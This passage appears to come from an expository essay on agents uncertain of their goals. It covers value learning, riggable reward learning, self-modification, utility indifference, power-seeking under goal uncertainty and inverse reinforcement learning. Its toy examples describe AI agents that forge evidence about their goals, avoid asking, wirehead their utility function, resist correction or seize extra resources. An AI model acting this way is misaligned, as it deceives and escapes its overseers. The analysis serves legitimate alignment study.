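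Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each latent variable accounts fully for the connection between X₁ and X₂, so that once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The theorem states when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses:

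Alice's variable is a function of every such variable Bob might use if and only if it can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

If her variable can be worked out from either observable alone, it is information that the two share. Everything they share goes through Bob's variable, so his variable determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. For her variable to be a function of his in both cases, it must be possible to work hers out from each observable separately.

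Temperature approximately meets this condition. Two well-separated portions of gas in a container have the same temperature, which one can measure in either portion. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no further information about the other. An agent that changed its theory of matter would therefore still find temperature in its new model if the new theory made the same predictions about the two portions and explained the connection between them.

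In the depot, a customer's order number might also qualify. Suppose the robot observes the label and the scratches on each of the two boxes. Both labels carry the order number, and given that number, one box provides no further information about the other. Any model that predicts these observations equally well and explains how the boxes are connected must then contain the order number in some form. But the theorem does not imply that the robot's goal was about orders, or determine whether an order counts as delivered when only one box has arrived. Wentworth and Lorell also note that such variables do not always exist.

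### Discovery or choice

If the robot decides that half a delivered parcel is worth half a point, it may have found out what its goal was all along, or it may have adopted a new goal that resembles the old one.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* makes a good case that when we learn that X consists of Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The water in the kettle would be as hot as before, so they shouldn't conclude that heat doesn't exist and that nothing valuable is left. On this view, their goal referred to moving particles before anyone had heard of them, and by discovering what heat is, they learned more about what they already wanted.

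In a harder example from the entry, people have used "warmth" for both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers, then discover that these are physically different. They might go on valuing both, or they might change their minds about one. Arbital acknowledges that "rescuing" a value is a recommendation about what to do, not a description of what must happen. Someone could have consistent goals after deciding to value the motion of particles or after ceasing to care about warmth altogether, so consistency alone cannot settle the choice for a person who is still undecided.

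The robot's cases support different readings. The parcel in the van is a case of discovery, because the old definition depends on location and the van isn't the customer's address. The robot has learned that a parcel can be scanned without being delivered, but its goal is the same. A returned parcel also scores 0 under that definition once it is back on the depot's shelf. If the engineer wanted to count past deliveries, she wrote the wrong table, but the table's meaning is clear.

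The split parcel is different. When half of it has arrived, one utility function gives 0 points, another gives 0.5 and a third gives 1. All three agree on parcels that arrive whole, the only kind the old model could represent. If the robot's goal depends only on the table and its old model, no fact makes any one of the three its original goal, so the robot has to choose. If the goal also depended on something outside the table, such as the engineer's wishes, there could be such a fact, and the robot could gather evidence about it.

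A robot with de Blanc's method in its program has nothing to choose, because the program computes the answer, and the robot could discover that answer by running it. But the method is then part of the robot's goal, and a programmer who preferred even steps in the corridor would have given it a different method.

### Why unlimited proof would not help

Suppose the robot had a device that correctly answered every question of arithmetic, including whether any given program stops. This device would overcome the limits that Gödel's and Turing's theorems place on the robot's reasoning. With it, the robot could find the best version of de Blanc's map without getting stuck and work out the best plan for each of the three ways of scoring half a parcel. The device still would not show which of the three to use, because each is consistent with the table and with all of arithmetic. If the engineer's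 wishes settle the matter, the robot needs evidence about the engineer, which arithmetic doesn't provide.

The problem also occurs in settings that are too simple for Gödel's theorems to apply. De Blanc's corridors have four and five squares, and a program can compute where any given series of moves will lead. Hibbard shows that a program can compute the utility function if the agent learns a finite model and its matching procedure always stops, which it may do by reporting that it found no match. Wentworth and Lorell's agents already agree on all their predictions about X₁ and X₂.

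The table neither implies nor rules out that half a parcel is worth half a point, which resembles the undecidability in Gödel's first theorem. But the engineer can settle the question by adding one line to the table, whereas a consistent system of arithmetic with an added axiom has a new Gödel sentence that it cannot prove.

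## Learning the goal from evidence while acting on it

The robot told to "do what the depot manager wants" needs evidence about what the manager wants, but parcels keep arriving while it gathers that evidence. So it has to act on a goal it only partly knows, and some of its actions, such as asking a question, affect how much it will know later.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed the *value learner*, a design for agents in this position. A value learner holds probabilities over several utility functions and updates them on evidence. At each step it chooses the action a that maximises

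Σ_h P(h | past, a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h).

Here h is a complete history, which records every action and observation up to a fixed last step. P(h | past, a) is the probability that the complete history will be h, given what has happened so far and that the agent now takes action a. U(h) is the score that utility function U gives to h. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given h. The agent therefore scores each possible future by the utility functions it would then believe in, and averages the scores.

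Suppose a shipment arrives, and the robot doesn't know whether the manager wants it sorted by destination or by weight. Let U₁ and U₂ be the corresponding utility functions, each with probability 1/2. Action A, sorting by destination, is worth 10 under U₁ and 0 under U₂. Action B, sorting by weight, is worth 0 under U₁ and 10 under U₂. Action C, a rough mixture of the two, is worth 6 under both. Without more information, A and B each have an expected score of 5 and C has 6, so the robot should choose C.

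The robot can also radio the manager first. The delay loses 1 point, and the robot may mishear the answer over the noisy line. If it hears the right answer 90% of the time, then after hearing "destination" it gives U₁ a probability of 0.9, so A is worth 9. B is likewise worth 9 after it hears "weight". Asking is therefore worth 9 − 1 = 8, more than the 6 from C. If the robot hears the right answer only 60% of the time, sorting as the answer suggests is worth 6, the same as C. Asking is then worth 5, so the robot chooses C without asking. Asking is better than C only when the reliability is above 70%. A value learner seeks information about its goal only to choose better actions, so it asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the lost time.

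The calculation works because the robot scores each future using the beliefs it would have in that future. If it used its present probabilities instead, it would expect its action to have an even chance of being wrong even after hearing an answer. Asking would seem to be worth 5 − 1 = 4, and the robot would never ask, however clear the line was.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing. Its example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, is an agent that assigns probability 1/2 to each of two possible goals, baking cakes and killing people. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask which goal is right. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, for an expected score of 1.5. If it asks, it will act on the answer. Suppose it scores the two possible outcomes of asking with its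 present probabilities. They then score 0.5 for the cake and 1.5 for the deaths, an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. If it instead scores each outcome with the probabilities it will have after hearing the answer, they score 1 and 3, an average of 2, so it asks.

### The rule for what counts as evidence

Dewey claims that a value learner can learn any utility function, provided its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function. The formula expresses this as P(U | h).

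The robot cannot learn all of this rule from experience. It can learn that the manager said "destination" and that he frowns at crates sorted by weight, but these facts don't imply that a frown is a bad sign for the robot's score. Another robot could have exactly the same beliefs about the depot and treat every frown as evidence that it was doing well, without either robot violating the laws of probability.

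A robot can learn part of the rule. For example, if it doesn't know whether the manager or the shift supervisor has final authority, it might find out from the staff handbook. But then it needs a rule for treating the handbook as evidence. No matter how many rules it learns this way, the robot has to start with one it didn't learn.

This raises a doubt about whether a value learner is ever ignorant of its goal. Its formula contains a single fixed function of histories:

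V(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) U(h).

The agent maximises the expected value of V from its first step to its last. One could therefore say that V was its real terminal goal all along, and that U₁ and U₂ are only parts of a calculation.

This correctly describes the agent's behaviour, but it leaves something to discover. An executor who has promised to carry out a sealed will knows what she has promised, but she has to open the envelope to find out who gets the house. Likewise, the robot can read V in its own program without knowing how to sort the shipment. Its program specifies the goal by reference, and the robot needs evidence to find out which utility function the reference picks out.

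In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx proposes a similar separation for minds like ours: a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity of basic value, and the mind aims at that value rather than at the signal. If this is right, people are value learners of a kind, and presumably they did not choose their rule for evidence either.

The executor's case depends on the will being in the envelope before she opens it. If she could write the will herself, opening the envelope would teach her nothing. So a value learner discovers its goal only if P(U | h) tracks something the learner doesn't control.

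### Steering the answer

Suppose the robot can earn 10 points if U₁ is right but only 4 if U₂ is right, because sorting by weight is slow. If it sorts the wrong way, it earns nothing. If asking the manager loses no points and his answer is reliable, the robot earns (10 + 4)/2 = 7 on average by asking. But suppose the manager writes his answer in the depot's log, where the robot can also write. If the robot's rule is "U₁ is right if 'destination' is written in the log", it can write "destination" there itself. Its formula gives this action a score of 10, so the robot prefers it to asking. But in half of all cases the manager wanted the crates sorted by weight, so by his standards the robot earns only 5 on average.

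The robot's arithmetic is correct, but its rule for evidence is flawed because it doesn't account for who made the entry. Under a better rule, a forged entry would leave the probabilities at 1/2 each. Forging the entry and sorting by destination would then be worth 5, and the robot would ask the manager.

Most ways of steering an answer are harder to exclude than forgery. Armstrong calls the general problem *motivated value selection*, in which an agent's present values lead it to manipulate the process that determines its later values. An agent that learns by asking people could choose those most likely to give a convenient answer, ask when they are tired, or use leading questions and ambiguous words. It could also exploit people's different reactions to similar choices. Many who would pull a lever to divert a runaway train towards one person would not push someone in front of the train,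 so an agent that generalises from examples could present whichever version gives the example it wants.

An agent may also avoid asking about its goal even when it knows what the answer would be. Suppose the agent in Armstrong's example has worked out that, if it asks, the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, since it will make one cake and value it fully. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 1/2 each, and causing three deaths is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

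No agent that treated the answer as ordinary evidence would behave like this. If you know that you will be 90% sure of something tomorrow, and that you'll have good reason to be, you should be 90% sure of it now. For an agent that follows Bayes's rule, the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, always equals its present probability. Armstrong asks the same of probabilities over utility functions:

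For every utility function U and every action a, the expected value of P(U) after a equals P(U) now.

The robot can still learn under this condition. The 90% reliable radio will move its probability for U₁ from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, so the average is still 0.5. Forging the log entry would violate the condition because it would move the probability from 0.5 to 1 for certain. Staying at 0.5 to avoid an answer that the agent can already predict would also violate it.

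However, the condition isn't strong enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will only learn whether cakes or deaths are the easy option shortly before it acts. If it learns nothing about its values, it will choose the easy option, with an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source would tell it that the hard option is the right one, it would make one of that and score 1, so it avoids the source. Yet hearing the source would not change its expected probability for cake, since cake is as likely as death to be the hard option.

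Armstrong's remedy is to require the condition to hold given any fact as well. Suppose an agent that learned cake is easy would conclude, if it asked, that cake is wrong. It must then draw that conclusion from "cake is easy" whether or not it asks, so it has nothing to gain by avoiding the question. He considered this a new result, but granted that the stronger condition might be too strong to be useful and that it was unclear how to build an agent that satisfied it.

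### Learning that is only partly learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. For simplicity, they let a reward function R score complete histories. In their example, a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent, and the parent's answer becomes the child's goal. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy, with a reward of 10 compared with 1 for the doctor's.

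They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if it consists in finding out facts about the environment. There must be a fixed rule that gives each reward function a probability in each possible environment μ, so that for every complete history h

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The child's actions affect what it knows about the environment, but not which environment it is in. A process is *unriggable* if the mixture of reward functions the agent ends up with, averaged over the histories that may follow, is the same whatever policy it adopts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. What the parents might say determines which of these terms fit the child's learning process.

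Suppose the parents agree on a career, but the child doesn't know which one. Asking either parent reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child instead knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues say this isn't really learning.

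Now suppose the parents' answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor". Asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because in some environments there is no fact about which career is right. Consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother becomes certain that banking is right, so banking must be right in every environment that fits her answer, including this one. A child who hears "doctor" from its father becomes certain that medicine is right, so medicine must also be right in this environment, which is a contradiction because only one career can be right.

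An agent can exploit this gap even though it cannot shift the odds. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to make its own side win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule that assigns the goal, so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, it is equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

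Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function. This doesn't help the chess player, because the counterpart leads to the same behaviour. An agent that learned this way would also reverse the rule and lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process ensures that there is a fact about the goal, but the designers may still have chosen the wrong one.

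A riggable process can also lead an agent to make a choice that is worse by every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking its mother, whichever career is right, and she will say "banker" while the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father leads to 1, so the child asks its mother. But asking the father would have scored higher by both the banker's reward function (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions leads an optimal agent to give up reward for certain in this way.

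The example was tested with a simulated robot on a 4-by-3 grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, is one step north of the robot, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the goal given by the first parent it visits, and until then it gives both goals equal weight. The comparison agent takes the right goal to be whatever the mother would say. In the last two columns, both agents are scored by her answer.

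| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Comparison agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
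| Both the same, "banker" or "doctor" equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but it makes the trip because its rule counts only the visit as evidence. In the second row, it also knows the answer and stays away from both parents so that banking still counts for half. The two agents do equally well only in the last row, where the process is uninfluenceable.

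Armstrong and colleagues describe a general way to make a process uninfluenceable, which is to define the goal by what would have happened under some fixed, imagined behaviour. If an agent's goal is to maximise whatever reward function someone *will* write down and put in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the function itself. A forged note doesn't help if the goal is instead the function that someone *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, because the forgery is no evidence of what that function is. The comparison agent on the grid works this way, and its imagined behaviour is "walk straight to the mother".

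The engineer could give the parcel robot such a goal by defining it in terms of what the manager would have written in a log the robot couldn't touch. This removes the reason for forgery but makes evidence harder to find. After ten years of robots in the depot, people may only be able to guess what the manager would have wanted without them. A goal of this kind is also hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what "asking" and "parent" mean.

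### Changing one's own utility function

The parcel robot may be able to tamper with itself as well as the log because, like Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, it is made of parts it could modify. In his posts *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017), which gave *The Pointers Problem* its name, Abram Demski asks how an agent can refer to values it cannot yet spell out and have the reference keep its target whatever the agent does. If the agent already has the right utility function, part of the answer is that it should score possible futures with the function it has now, not with whatever number its scoring module would produce in those futures. The problem is harder for an agent that must learn the function from people it can influence. Assistance games, in which a person and a machine act together towards a goal that only the person knows, address the same difficulty.

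Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove results for the simpler case. In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the agent's utility function or policy for the next step. They compare three kinds of agent that evaluate the future differently.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Predicts its later actions from | Result |
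|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or its later policy | Gives itself a utility function that everything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Doesn't mind whether it modifies itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will then have | Makes only harmless changes |

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets it type a command that changes its own utility function. A hedonistic agent would set the function to return the maximum, 1, in every situation. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, the highest possible, and it would then have no reason to play well. An ignorant agent might type the same command by accident, because it doesn't account for the change's effect on its later moves.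 A realistic agent foresees that its later self would stop trying to win, which is bad according to its present utility function, so it doesn't type the command.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy the realistic agent later adopts will choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also does not settle whether the agent would hack the program that runs the chessboard, since that would change the agent's observations and not its utility function.

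This result seems at first to conflict with the cake example. Judging the future by the present utility function protects the agent here, but it led the agent in that example to refuse to learn. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent's utility function itself changes as it learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

To avoid this problem, a value learner should keep V, its rule for evidence, fixed and let only the probabilities change. In the shipment example with the 90% reliable radio, suppose the robot's present utility function is the even mixture of U₁ and U₂. Action C then scores 6, while a later self that asks and follows the answer scores only 4, so a realistic robot would disable its radio. If its present utility function is V, the same later self scores 8, because V already specifies how an answer will count, and the robot will protect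 the radio.

This makes a mistaken rule permanent. A realistic robot whose rule trusts any entry in the log will protect that rule too, and Everitt and colleagues note that such agents resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. Armstrong suggests a different design, an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. Suppose its goal is u and a signal instructs it to adopt v. From then on it maximises

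v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch),

where each E is the score it would expect in that case. If the robot expects 7 points by staying with u and 4 by switching to v, the switch comes with a credit of 7 − 4 = 3, and its expected total is 7 either way. It therefore has no reason to block the signal or to bring it about. Until the signal arrives it acts purely on u, and afterwards purely on v.

Armstrong notes that the indifferent robot would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. It might also let the receiver for the signals break down, since it gains nothing by receiving them. Such a robot accepts corrections to its goal but never looks for them, so it is a poor model of an agent that discovers its goal. The value learner does ask questions, but how well it asks them is limited by its rule for evidence.

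Everitt and colleagues' result also assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on its self-modifications, which may not hold in practice. If other people could read the robot's utility function, they might treat it differently after a change. For example, a customer might hand over his antique clock only if he could see that the robot placed great value on clocks. The robot could then gain by changing its utility function, even by its old goal of earning points for deliveries. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses an artificial agent that modifies its own utility function, contrary to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis.

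### Whether an agent that doesn't know its goal should gather power

*Alignment is not intelligent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent without a known goal should prepare for as many goals as possible, because it may have one later. The post concludes that the agent should gather power, since more power means more options. If this argument worked, an agent could derive a goal from the fact that it doesn't know its goal.

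The value learner's formula makes it possible to test this. Suppose the robot gives probability 1/2 to some utility function U and 1/2 to its exact opposite, −U, and will never learn which is right. Then every history h has the expected score

½U(h) − ½U(h) = 0.

Sorting the crates, smashing them and taking over the whole depot all rank equally. More power would let the robot bring about larger and smaller values of U, but it can't tell which it should want.

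Now suppose the robot will find out tomorrow which function is right. It can bring about any value of U between −3 and 3 with its own two belts, or between −10 and 10 with every belt in the depot. Whether the right function turns out to be U or −U, it will score 3 with its own belts and 10 with all of them. If taking control of the other belts lowers its score by less than 7 points, the robot should do it today. So the argument has some force for an agent that expects to learn its goal and already cares how well it will achieve it.

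Even then, the conclusion depends on which goals are possible. They need not be exact opposites, and some may rule out gathering power. Suppose there is an even chance that the manager would strongly object to the robot taking over the other belts, which would subtract 20 points. Taking them is then worth 10 − ½ × 20 = 0 points on average, so the robot should keep to its own two belts, which earn 3 points.

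The discussion under the post centers on an agent whose goal is to make cups, but which knows that at midnight on New Year's Eve its goal will switch to making paperclips. All it can do is start a paperclip factory, which takes six hours to begin production. Two of the three language models consulted chose to start the factory at 18:00, so that production would begin at midnight. One participant replied that the agent wouldn't care when it started the factory, because every starting time leads to the same number of cups. If its program breaks ties at random, it will choose a random time.

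The reply is right about an agent whose goal really is cups. At midnight this agent gets a new goal; it doesn't discover that it wanted paperclips all along. Its present utility function gives the new goal no weight. An agent that started the factory at 18:00 for its own later satisfaction would be maximising whatever utility function it will have later, as the hedonistic agent does. It would do even better by adopting a goal that needs no factory, if it could.

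*Alignment is not intelligent* defends the argument by comparing the agent to an air passenger who accepts a free baggage allowance she doesn't need, because her plans may change. The post argues that something might be valuable even if one's utility function doesn't yet register it, so an intelligent agent should treat "unknown" as a third category besides "valuable" and "not valuable". But the passenger already cares how her trip will go, and the allowance serves that goal. The participant who defended the cup-maker's indifference made the same point about someone who hates chocolate but will love it tomorrow. Stocking up today makes sense if he wants to enjoy himself both today and tomorrow. A value learner can also represent "unknown", since it assigns probabilities to several utility functions, but the cup-maker's program cannot, and more intelligence would not give it that ability.

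Gödel's first theorem doesn't save the argument either. There are truths that an agent cannot prove, but the theorem doesn't show that any statement one likes may be among them, and "there is a goal every rational agent ought to pursue" is not a sentence of arithmetic. So the theorem gives a careful agent no reason to prepare for such a goal. Even if the goal existed, the cup-maker would have no reason to prepare for it, because preparing wouldn't produce any more cups.

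## Inferring a goal from behaviour, and why the answer is not unique

An agent that cannot find its goal in its program, and has nobody to ask, can still watch what it does. The trained sorting network is in this position, as is a visitor to the depot who wonders what the robot is for. The standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies which reward functions can explain a given policy. One intended use was to find out what a natural system is optimising.

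### The condition a reward function must satisfy

In the simplest version of the problem, the observer knows the agent's whole policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ. She also assumes that the policy is optimal. Only the reward function is unknown. (Ng and Russell also treat the more realistic case in which she has seen only a limited number of runs.)

Let R be a column of numbers whose entry R(s) is the reward for being in state s. The actions in each state are numbered so that the agent takes action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities for action 1, and P_a the table for another action a. Let V be the column of values the agent gets by following its policy from each state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by γ, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

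Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the rest from the definition of an optimal policy. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to a better next state on average, so P₁V must be at least as large as P_aV in every row. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a.

Suppose the robot is either at the loading door (s₀) or at the belt (s₁), and at each step it chooses where to be next. An observer sees that it always goes to the belt and stays there. Let r₀ and r₁ be the unknown rewards for the two places, and let γ = 0.9. Staying at the belt forever is worth r₁ + 0.9r₁ + 0.81r₁ + … = 10r₁. Starting at the door and then going to the belt is worth r₀ + 0.9 × 10r₁ = r₀ + 9r₁. The condition requires 10r₁ ≥ r₀ + 9r₁, which simplifies to r₁ ≥ r₀.

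So watching the robot forever would show only that the belt is at least as rewarding as the door. The rewards for the door and the belt, respectively, could be 0 and 1, −7 and −3, or 2 and 1,000.

They could also both be 0. If R is zero everywhere, the left side of the condition is zero whatever the transition probabilities are, so the condition holds. It holds for every policy in every environment, because every policy is optimal when nothing earns any reward. The same is true if every state has the same reward, such as 5. Requiring the observed policy to be strictly better than the alternatives would exclude these cases, but it would still leave every pair with r₁ > r₀.

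*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy and suggests choosing the reward function that most distinguishes the observed policy from the others. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell also add a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few states, and they note that other rules of thumb might be useful. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the function that most distinguishes the robot's policy is r₀ = −1 and r₁ = 1. Under this function, the robot dislikes the door as much as it likes the belt. Its behaviour doesn't support this conclusion, since it would behave the same way if it were indifferent to the door.

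### Potential shaping

Some reward functions look very different and yet lead to the same optimal behaviour. Suppose the robot earns its point for carrying a parcel from the door to the belt, so that R pays 1 for moving from s₀ to s₁ and 0 for anything else. The best policy is then to go back and forth. Now choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*, and define a new reward for moving from s to s′:

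R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 0.9, Φ(s₀) = 0 and Φ(s₁) = 5, the rewards change as follows.

| Move | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door to belt | 1 | 4.5 − 0 | 5.5 |
| Stay at belt | 0 | 4.5 − 5 | −0.5 |
| Belt to door | 0 | 0 − 5 | −5 |
| Stay at door | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |

Going back and forth is still the best policy under R′, even though someone who took R′ for the robot's goal would say that the robot loves arriving at the belt and hates going back to the door. The policy is worth about 5.26 from the door under both functions, while from the belt it is worth about 4.74 under R and −0.26 under R′. If the robot stays at the belt for one step before resuming its trips, it loses about 0.47 under either function.

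This is because the added terms cancel. When the robot reaches a state, it gains that state's discounted potential, and on the next step it loses the same amount. Only the starting state's potential remains, so every policy is worth 5 less than before when it starts at the belt and the same as before when it starts at the door. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the general formula, in which the value of any policy from state s under the new reward is its old value minus Φ(s). The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change.

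*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced this kind of shaping to help programs learn faster by giving them hints. Other kinds of hints can change what the program should do. Klassen quotes researchers who trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but didn't punish it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. With a potential, riding away would have lost as much reward as riding back gained. The paper also proves that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change certain to preserve the optimal policy if one knows nothing more about the environment.

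### When the ambiguity matters

An observer who can't tell R from R′ may not need to. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for this. Let f(R) be everything that unlimited data of some kind would reveal if R were the true reward function, and let g(R) be what someone wants to work out from R. The data are good enough for this purpose if

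f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all reward functions R₁ and R₂.

In other words, any two reward functions that the data can't separate must give the same answer. Confusing R with R′ does no harm if someone wants only the best policy for the robot. This is still true if the door starts jamming half the time, because the potentials cancel whatever the transition probabilities are.

However, the cancellation depends on γ. Suppose γ falls to 0.5, making the robot's planning more short-sighted. Under R, it should still go back and forth. But under R′, with the rewards in the table unchanged, each trip back to the door loses 5 now and gains only half of 5.5 on the next step, so the robot does better to stay at the belt and lose 0.5 each time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use such differences to narrow down the reward, with demonstrations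 under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

Other kinds of ambiguity cause trouble as soon as the environment changes. Suppose the robot that always stays at the belt could also go to a storage shelf. Its behaviour shows that the belt is at least as rewarding as the door and the shelf, but not how the door and the shelf compare. This is harmless while the belt is open. If the manager closes the belt, one reward function that fits all the data sends the robot to the door and another sends it to the shelf. An agent that wants to know its own goal would presumably want to resolve this kind of ambiguity, since it can learn what it does in familiar conditions by watching itself.

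The zero reward is worse because every behaviour maximises it, including the observed one. A second robot built to maximise it might do anything, even in the original depot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the difficulty of reliably identifying rewards from demonstrations as an inherent problem of IRL.

### When the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is

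So far the observer has assumed that the agent acts optimally. If it does, she can learn more by watching it in more environments, for example with the belt closed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and find an ambiguity that more environments may not remove.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p, the *planner*, is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. To separate this problem from any shortage of data, they assume that the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that have never come up, so further observation would teach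 her nothing.

Even so, every reward function R is compatible with the observed behaviour, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns the observed policy π.

Suppose the robot puts fragile parcels on the left belt and the rest on the right, except that it always sends tall, narrow boxes right, even when they contain vases. At least four pairs fit its behaviour. The last column shows what a second, perfectly competent robot would do with each reward function as its goal.

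| Planner | Reward function | What the second robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest score, but takes tall boxes for sturdy ones | R: 1 for the correct belt, 0 for the wrong one | Send every fragile parcel left |
| Picks the highest score, without errors | 1 for whatever the robot in fact does, 0 otherwise | Copy the robot, tall boxes included |
| Picks the lowest score, and takes tall boxes for sturdy ones | −R | Put every parcel on the wrong belt |
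| Follows a fixed routine and ignores rewards | 0 everywhere | Anything at all |

The third row is an example of a general rule. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to the negative of that function. Then −p with −R behaves exactly like p with R, because the two minus signs cancel. Behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish a rational agent that wants something from a perfectly anti-rational agent that wants the reverse.

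An agent can lose a great deal by acting on the wrong pair. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for a given reward function. If any reward function might be the true one, every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. Suppose the second robot has to place a single parcel and scores 1 for the correct belt and −1 for the wrong one, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the robot has no idea which belt is correct, it can toss a coin, which gives an average regret of 1, and no other method has a better worst case.

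### Whether simplicity picks out the true pair

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't single out the true pair of planner and reward under a natural measure of simplicity, *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of it.

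They begin by showing that some of the unhelpful pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair. Suppose the shortest program for the robot's policy is 10,000 bits long. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns any pair that fits the policy into a program for the policy. If that instruction takes 50 bits, no such pair can be shorter than 9,950 bits, because otherwise the policy would have a program shorter than 10,000 bits. Now take the pair with a zero reward and a planner that ignores rewards. This planner is the policy's program plus an instruction to return that policy whatever the reward. If the instruction and the zero reward together take 100 bits, the pair is at most 10,100 bits long, which is within 150 bits of the simplest pair. A similar argument covers the pair that rewards the robot for whatever it does.

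The opposite pair, (−p, −R), also has nearly the same complexity as (p, R), because one only has to add two minus signs.

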